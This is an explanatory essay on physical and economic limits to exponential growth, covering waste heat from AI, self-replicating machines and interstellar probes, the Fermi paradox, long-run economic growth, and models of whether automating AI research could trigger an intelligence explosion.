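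### Waste heat from AI

Several papers from 2026 treat heat as a limit on the growth of AI. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grows by 15% a year, the rate they give for AI's recent electricity use, the Earth will reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. However, they apply this rate to all the energy humanity uses. They put AI's share of the world's electricity in 2024 at only 1.5%, or about 0.05 TW, and that figure covers all data centres. If only this part grew by 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to reach 20 TW, and the Earth would reach the boiling point in about 107 years.

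Boiling is also a poor threshold. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. By coincidence, AI's power use would also take about 67 years to reach 1,200 TW if it grew at 15% a year. That would warm the surface by 0.7°C before feedbacks if none of the power were solar. Even that much warming would require a 24,000-fold increase in AI's energy use.

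In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a much shorter deadline of 6.5 years. They start from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it radiates, which is now about 1.36 watts per square metre. They calculate that at this rate the planet will warm by another 0.3°C in that time and pass the 1.5°C threshold that governments have adopted as a goal. Most of the imbalance is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, although Zhu and Zhu describe it as waste heat. The imbalance is about 700 TW, compared with 20 TW for all human energy use and 0.05 TW for data centres. At their 2024 rate, data centres would take about 90,000 years to release enough heat to warm the planet by 0.3°C.

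In another of their scenarios, uncontrolled AI growth shortens the deadline to four or five years. For waste heat alone to do that, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over that period, which is 10 to 20 times humanity's entire energy use. No construction programme could supply that much power so soon.

Clean energy doesn't remove the heat limit, but some kinds postpone it much further than others. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls carbon-free energy only a temporary remedy, because expanding it would still heat the atmosphere. This is right for nuclear power but much less so for solar panels on dark ground. An earlier paper by Zhu and Zhu, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), treated solar and wind power as adding no new heat. That is a reasonable approximation for wind, but for solar it depends on how dark the ground beneath the panels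 is.

AI could also do more with the same energy. Computers release about 100,000 times as much heat per operation as the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information, according to Zhu and Zhu. Chips will probably never get close to that minimum at useful speeds, but they have much more room to improve than motors or lamps. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would allow almost seven more doublings of computing without extra heat.

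Some companies plan to put data centres in orbit, where their waste heat would not warm the Earth. Heat would still limit them, because a computer in a vacuum can cool itself only by radiation. A flat radiator at 27°C sheds about 0.9 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of more than a square kilometre.

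## Growth that is limited by distance

A colony of replicators can start to grow more slowly while plenty of material and energy remain, because the unused material is too far away. Machines in the middle of a crowded colony are surrounded by other machines. Machines at the edge can still build on unused ground, but the edge grows more slowly than the colony.

### Squares and cubes

Freitas and Merkle describe identical square machines that spread over a flat surface, such as a lunar plain, and take all their materials from it. Each machine places its copies against its own sides. The population doubles until the fourth cycle, when neighbours start to block all four sides of the machines in the middle. After that, only machines at the boundary can copy themselves. For one layout, the population after n cycles is then 2n² − 6n + 8.

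| Copying cycles | Machines if all of them keep copying | Machines if only those at the edge can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |

Suppose the edge of a colony moves outward at a constant speed v. After a time t, a round colony on a surface has a radius of vt and an area of πv²t², so the number of machines grows as the square of time. In space, the colony fills a sphere with a volume of (4/3)πv³t³, and the number grows as the cube. If N = bt³, where b is a constant, the growth rate is

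(dN/dt)/N = 3bt²/(bt³) = 3/t

On a surface, the same calculation gives a growth rate of 2/t. The speed cancels out. Ships that are twice as fast fill eight times the volume in the same time, but in any given year that volume grows by the same percentage as it would with slower ships.

| Years of expansion at constant speed | Growth rate on a surface (per year) | Growth rate in space (per year) | Years until the next doubling in space |
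|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 3% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

The colony still adds more machines every year than it did the year before. Only the percentage falls.

### When the edge takes over

A colony that fills space evenly can grow at a rate r only if its radius R grows at r/3, which means that its edge has to move at a speed of rR/3. Exponential growth therefore ends when the colony reaches

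largest radius = 3v/r

where v is now the highest speed at which replicators can travel. On a surface, the 3 becomes a 2.

Suppose a colony on a planet doubles every year. If its edge can advance only a metre a day, exponential growth ends at a radius of about one kilometre. If the colony can ship new machines 1,000 kilometres a day, the formula gives a radius of about a million kilometres, far larger than the Earth's. Distance therefore hardly limits an industry that has trucks and ships.

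Scattering seeds works for the same reason. Freitas and Merkle point out that many well-separated starting points postpone the change from exponential to polynomial growth, because the colonies don't obstruct one another. A thousand separate patches of square machines could reach a total of 16,000 machines before their edges slowed them down, ten doublings more than a single patch. Eventually the machines fill the gaps between patches, and the surface runs out of room.

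Nothing can travel between the stars faster than light. In Freitas and Merkle's example, interstellar probes grow in number by 0.2% a year and travel at 10% of the speed of light. By the formula, they can fill space exponentially only out to 150 light years. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing exponentially only out to 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star, even if it expanded at the speed of light.

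### Taking Mercury apart

Distances inside the solar system are short enough to allow a lot of fast growth. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, and a voyage of a few years delays growth in the same way as any other construction lag. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 19 trillion times humanity's energy use. Energy use would have to double 44 times to reach that level, compared with fewer than 13 times to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The 44 doublings would take about 1,300 years at one every 30 years, or 44 years at one a year.

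In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose collecting much of this energy with a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury. The swarm would be a huge number of separate mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than the mirrors need.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but humanity would need almost three billion years to supply it at today's rate of energy use. The plan therefore starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power the first mines. Electromagnetic launchers throw the mined material into space, and automated factories turn it into solar collectors. These beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining.

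Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors arrives at Mercury as useful energy. A tenth of this energy lifts material, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half of the material can be made into collectors, and five years pass before these are in orbit and working. Under these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

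On these figures, a collector takes less than three days to deliver the energy needed to make another, so nearly all of the doubling time comes from the five-year wait. The lag equation used earlier for factories, λP·exp(λL) = 1, gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months. If making each collector took ten times as much energy, the doubling time would rise only to about 13 months, and the whole job would take roughly 50 years. This supports Armstrong and Sandberg's view that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works.

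Heat is a more serious difficulty. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the planet's core, but the mining would release far more heat. If the nine-tenths of the energy that doesn't lift material became heat at Mercury, the surface would have to be about 13,000 kelvins to radiate it away in four years. The Sun's surface is about 5,800 kelvins. Even if the heat were only a tenth of the lifting energy, a surface at 1,000 kelvins would take about 1,300 years to radiate it away. Processing most of the material in orbit and using radiators much larger than the planet would both help. The 31-year timetable shows how fast the energy feedback could run if heat were no obstacle, so it is a poor guide to how long the work would take.

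In the paper, the swarm supplies the energy to launch self-copying probes straight to every reachable galaxy, since a longer trip only takes more time. With 30-gram replicators, each carried by a fusion rocket that weighs 15 tonnes at launch, the swarm would need about six hours to supply that energy. With 500-ton replicators, it would need 11,400 years. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

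| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance reached, as measured today (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

Probes can reach only galaxies within a finite distance, however long they travel, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the rest out of reach. Going from one galaxy to 4.1 billion takes only 32 doublings. Replicators could reach nearly every star in two or three generations, so almost all of the time would go into travel.

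### A probe that builds a factory

The computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested self-copying interstellar probes in 1974. People often call them von Neumann probes, but Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever described one.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the first detailed design. It enlarges the fusion-powered probe from Daedalus, a British study of a flight past a nearby star. The self-copying version weighs 10.7 million tonnes at launch, of which 10.1 million are fusion fuel. It travels at 12% of the speed of light, stops at another star and puts a 443-ton seed on a small moon of a giant planet.

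If the seed started building a new probe at once, it would need 390,000 years. Instead it spends 500 years building more of itself, doubling about every 54 years, until it is a factory of about 350,000 tonnes that can make one probe in 500 years. With 1,000 years of growth, the factory could make three probes every two years, and with 1,500 years, it would use up the whole moon in 33 years.

Because each generation takes a thousand years, ordinary probes do better at first. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, compared self-copying probes with probes built at home. Home-built probes that each visit one star return more information until the search covers about 1,000 stars, out to 100 light years. Home-built probes that each visit many stars can compete for longer, but self-copying probes do better once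 the search passes a million stars.

### Tipler's argument

The physicist Frank Tipler, extending Michael Hart's 1975 argument, used self-replicating probes to argue that humanity is alone in the galaxy. He reasoned that any advanced civilisation could build them, and that they would spread everywhere in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Since we see none here, he concluded that no such civilisation has existed. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites published estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, which is about ten billion years old.

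This argument doesn't depend on exponential growth. Suppose a probe like Freitas's travels ten light years in about 80 years and then spends 1,000 years making a copy. The colony's edge moves at just under 1% of the speed of light and crosses the galaxy, about 100,000 light years wide, in roughly 11 million years. For most of that time the number of probes grows only as the square of time, because the galaxy is a thin disc.

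The argument depends on a strong assumption about behaviour. Tipler's later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), assumes that intelligent life will inevitably expand off its home planet and never stop. If civilisations usually stop, or never start, an empty solar system is little evidence of how many there are. But a single civilisation that kept expanding, at any point in the galaxy's history, would be enough to fill the galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) notes that critics therefore distrust any explanation that requires every civilisation to make the same choice.

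Kipping extends the calculation to the whole universe. Each expanding region grows roughly as the cube of time, and the expansion of the universe slows this growth further. Regions spreading at 10% of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, would fill half the universe by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced one. Kipping's model is deliberately simple and leaves out reasons an expansion might stall.

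### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 by arguing that if the probes multiplied without restraint, they would consume the galaxy, so no wise civilisation would build them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives their figures as 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, or about a million years.

That number is far too large for machines like Freitas's. If that many probes used all the matter in the galaxy, each would weigh about 0.03 grams. Distance would also end the doubling much sooner. With one doubling every 7,000 years and a top speed of 10% of the speed of light, exponential growth would stop at a radius of about 3,000 light years. The danger Sagan and Newman had in mind doesn't depend on exponential growth, because probes behind the edge of the expansion could go on taking apart each planetary system they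 had reached.

Wiley replies that designers could prevent runaway copying. Tipler had suggested safeguards that would stop a faulty copy from working, and computers copy huge amounts of data with almost no undetected errors. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that the risk of runaway copying in the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

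The comparison assumes that a probe is no more likely than a cell to go wrong each time it is copied, even though cells have had billions of years to evolve ways of repairing errors. A tumour also dies with its host, whereas a runaway probe could keep spreading. If Wiley is right, careful builders could avoid the outcome Sagan and Newman describe, but the argument cannot show that every builder would be careful.

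Other critics argue that the probes would fail before travelling far. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that copying errors make later errors more likely until the probes break down. Each civilisation would then be surrounded by only a small sphere of probes. Kowald derives this from limited resources and limited lifespans, which apply to any probe. However, builders could make errors much rarer by having each probe check its instructions against several stored copies, as Freitas's design does.

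Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some probes might mutate into predators that eat the others. Wiley answers that predators would have trouble catching prey that always moves outward at full speed, and that they too must stop to reproduce. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which uses standard equations for predators and prey, also finds that predators would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain the probes' absence.

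Peacock (2018) argues in *Fermi and Lotka* that dangers in space would keep the spread from being exponential. He draws on a pattern in scientific publishing, where the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². He expects the number of species that survive n serious threats to fall in a similar way, and thinks the same probably holds for probes, though he says this needs more study.

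Steady losses alone wouldn't have this effect. If each probe makes three copies and half of them are lost, every generation is still 1.5 times as large as the one before. Hazards stop the spread only if losses outnumber new copies, or if one shared flaw disables all the probes. Peacock is right that the spread would not stay exponential, but distance alone ensures that. An answer to Tipler would have to show that hazards stop the edge of the spread from advancing.

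### 8,200 years of 2% growth

The economist Robin Hanson applied a limit of this kind to the whole economy in *Limits to growth* (2009), arguing that today's growth cannot continue for another ten thousand years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, would multiply by 10²⁰⁰ in that time. The solar system has roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms and the galaxy 10⁷⁰.

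Karnofsky's 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* uses a slower growth rate of 2% a year, at which the economy doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today, or several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth could last at most about 250 years before reaching such limits if output doubled every year, and at most 20 years if it doubled every month.

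Growth would end before these dates, because nobody could reach the whole galaxy in time. Even light reaches only about 140 stars in 20 years. If output grew only in proportion to the matter in use, 2% growth would end at a radius of about 150 light years. After 8,200 years of expansion at constant speed, growth would have fallen to 0.04% a year.

The same problem affects an estimate that Karnofsky takes from Murphy's blog, Do the Math (2011). If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it matches the Sun's output within 1,400 years and the output of all the galaxy's 100 billion stars 1,100 years later. But light travels only 1,100 light years in that time, and no more than about 24 million stars lie within that distance. Even if every star were as bright as the Sun and people expanded at the speed of light, the energy available would fall below the trend after about 700 of those years.

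The main objection, as with Murphy's heat limit, is that economic value can grow without more atoms or energy. The economist Bryan Caplan raised it against Hanson on Econlib (2009). If virtual reality let everyone rule a simulated utopia, and people accepted virtual goods in place of real ones, Caplan asked, how could a shortage of atoms stop them from having whatever they want? Hanson thought such experiences, however enjoyable, were unlikely to be worth many orders of magnitude more than life today.

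Karnofsky tests the objection in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 300 million times today's annual output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, an economy growing at 2% would match their combined value after 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better.

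A commenter on *This Can't Go On* objected that the apparent absurdity of a world-sized economy for every atom doesn't prove that value has a physical limit. Counting atoms does understate what matter can do. Three hundred on-off switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. If value could rise with the number of possible arrangements, 10⁷⁰ would not be a limit. But people would have to keep valuing new arrangements enormously more than old ones, and nothing in human experience suggests that they could.

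Karnofsky accepts that the argument does not prove that 2% growth cannot last that long, but he asks why anyone should expect it to, when growth at this pace is only a couple of hundred years old.

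## AI systems that improve AI

Distance hardly limits software. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and a company can copy it to another data centre in minutes or hours. But a copy does nothing without chips to run on, so

number of copies running = total compute / compute per copy

This is the formula for the village spring, with compute in place of water. Unlike bacteria, which need many generations to reach their limit, AI systems can reach theirs almost at once. After that, their number grows only as fast as the limit rises. Companies can raise the limit by buying more chips, or by improving the software so that each copy needs less compute. AI systems can help improve the software, and so help raise their own limit.

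*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI can generate a day. It divides that by the 500,000 or so tokens that models produced on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day.

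The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top human researcher would need no more computing to run than today's systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. Better software would reduce the computing needed, but perhaps not quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year. If that number tripled each year, reducing the computing needed per model a thousandfold would take over six years, unless AI sped up the research.

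### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted by the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

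In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a timetable for this process. In his model, the AI systems doing the research run on the computers they are making faster, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", later compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 more on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking to 0.25% of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If each causes 1.0006 more, the reaction grows 400-fold over the same number of rounds. A tiny difference in how many further improvements each improvement makes possible could matter as much for AI.

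*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. AI research need not cross it at any particular level of AI ability. Several companies that share their improvements could cross it together even if none could alone.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed at which a system improves as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, that effort grows as AI gets better, but the difficulty may grow too.

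### The software feedback model

Economists have a model that puts numbers on both parts of Bostrom's fraction. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI software it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, or how many AI researchers a unit of compute can run. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which stood for a growth rate in earlier sections, here measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy improvements run out. If both exponents are 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before.

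With a constant number of human researchers and β above zero, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C, the amount of labour rises with efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If the ratio is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

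Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. The table compares two cases, one in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last and one in which it needs 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (tripling each time) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months taken |
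|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress gets harder in both cases. In the first, where the returns to research are 0.63, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. In the second, where they are 1.71, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings fit within eight months.

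Progress can be fast for a while even if the returns are below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in ten months. With returns of 3, the doublings take 30 days, 19 days, 12 days and so on, and efficiency in this mathematical model becomes infinite in less than three months.

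### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β before AI automates anything, because the equation also applies to human labour. If the number of researchers grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. In computing generally, the typical algorithm has improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers has grown by about 7% a year, so the ratio is roughly 4. The table shows this and other estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the estimate in the last row, which Chan and colleagues use.

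| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range of uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Learning from less data in video games | 1.6 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
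| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough | Eth and Davidson |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the three | Ho and Whitfill |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large, and only one of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges lies entirely above 1. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses people whose ideas helped but who worked in neighbouring fields.

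Eth and Davidson first raise the estimated returns to roughly 1 to 4, because most of the studies cover only the efficiency of training and ignore other improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew quickly in the years the data come from and may have caused some of the progress. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range extends well above and below the threshold.

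Chan and colleagues work out the consequences of Ho and Whitfill's averages, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, which is about the current pace, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. On the same assumptions, efficiency would become infinite in the model less than two months later.

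This value of λ seems too high, since it would mean that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although they usually get in each other's way. Some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from growing compute. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, the returns would be 0.99, and growth would be almost exactly exponential.

The model also treats a better AI system as equivalent to more copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number would be enough, adding more mediocre AI researchers helps less than the model assumes, but improving their ability helps more, so the objection could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely.

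*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several sectors whose research helps one another. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is above 1, where the matrix records how strongly each sector speeds up the others. The largest eigenvalue plays a similar role in von Neumann's economy. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

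Like any growth that a model projects to become infinite in a finite time, this growth would first reach a limit that the model leaves out. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include a limit on how efficient software can become. They estimate a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

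### How strong the loop is now

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a human expert needs. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months. Progress is uneven, however. In company reports that Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solve few complex debugging problems.

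At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and a report from Anthropic of a roughly fourfold gain for one of its models. Both figures rely on people's own judgement. Anthropic's engineers also added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better research.

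The loop sustains itself only if each further improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next one, however large the total speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues measure improvements in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Making software about 15% more efficient adds one point. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate the returns to research at 1, which means each point must make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. This is about 60% of the gain needed, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

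This result could easily be wrong in either direction. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. The returns to research would then be about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, which AI already exceeds. In another of their methods, one point is worth about 15 to 30% more copies of the old system. Companies would then have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI before the loop could sustain itself, and nobody outside the companies knows what share they spend now.

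### The time it takes to go round the loop

In practice, AI improves in steps. Researchers design a change, train a model, test it and use it to work on the next change. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

The equation dA/dt = A² treats growth as continuous, though it happens in steps. If A starts at 1, the equation takes it to infinity after one unit of time. Suppose instead that A changes only once per loop, when A² is added to it. It then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and over 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any finite number of loops. If no loop can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date, so A cannot reach infinity by then.

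Singular growth is possible only if the loops become shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The gain per loop then hardly matters, since even adding 1 to A each time would make A grow without bound.

In Solomonoff's timetable, the first doubling of computer speed takes 24 months, the second 12, the third 6, and so on, for a total of 48 months. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

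| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Months needed with no minimum | Months needed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48.0 | 63 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 48.0 | 93 |

The two timetables are identical up to the fourth doubling. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

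Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each loop improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off, as on a logistic curve.

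The third phase depends on the percentage gain not rising from one loop to the next. If it did rise, growth would remain super-exponential even with a fixed generation time.

The minimum length of the loop depends on what is being improved. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a new method of making chips can take decades to develop. The largest training runs take three months or more, while the ninth doubling of efficiency takes only about two weeks in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. To keep up that pace, researchers would have to find several doublings for each large training run, or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.

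Training could also become faster. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of three to shorten the run and a factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Repeating this would keep reducing the generation time, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum eventually. That seems right, because experiments and training both involve steps that have to happen in order. His result rules out infinite growth, but progress could still be dangerously fast. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

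### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. More researchers sharing the same chips would each have less compute for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Suppose AI increases research labour a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stays the same. If labour can replace experiments completely, research effort might also rise nearly a thousandfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, it will not rise at all. An intermediate formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, multiplies powers of the two inputs:

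research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

With these exponents, a thousand times as much labour produces ten times as much research effort.

Ho and Whitfill apply this formula to figures for AI companies, where compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, the number of researchers about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. When compute and the number of researchers both grow, the returns to research are close to 1. If compute is fixed, only labour's one-third share of the formula remains, so the returns fall to about 0.3 and a software explosion could not sustain itself.

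The exponents are hard to estimate because researchers have little reason to learn to work without more compute when it is growing quickly. Whitfill and Wu, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, tried to measure how companies substitute between compute and researchers as prices change, but their results were inconclusive.

Whether a software-only explosion is possible depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. If better software makes it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher can run experiments of that size. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a company that spends as much compute on experiments as on one such run can do only 100 of them, however efficient its software. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs,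 the limited evidence available suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible.

Small experiments can be useful. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also waste less compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it once the result is clear. But a study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help most at large scale. Small experiments could miss such ideas, and a company whose compute stopped growing would have fewer chances to look for them at new scales.

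### Data and ceilings

AI models need data as well as computation. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers now rely more on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. AI research suits this method because a computer can test whether a change to a training program makes it faster, whereas an answer in biology may require weeks in a laboratory.

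AI might become extremely good at improving software without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks where nobody can score its answers. The length of task that METR measures could also go to infinity without AI becoming generally superhuman, because that would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

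Some improvements also have low limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Similarly, if two processes each take half the compute needed to run a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole model becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would come in a spurt, then stop until AI could improve the other process too.

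Ord lists several higher ceilings. Silicon chips have a maximum efficiency, which other kinds of hardware might exceed. Neural networks may be far from the best way to use a given amount of compute. A larger supply of energy and matter could support more intelligence, but distance would slow expansion beyond the solar system. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, or sooner if the AI that starts it cannot get past some obstacle.

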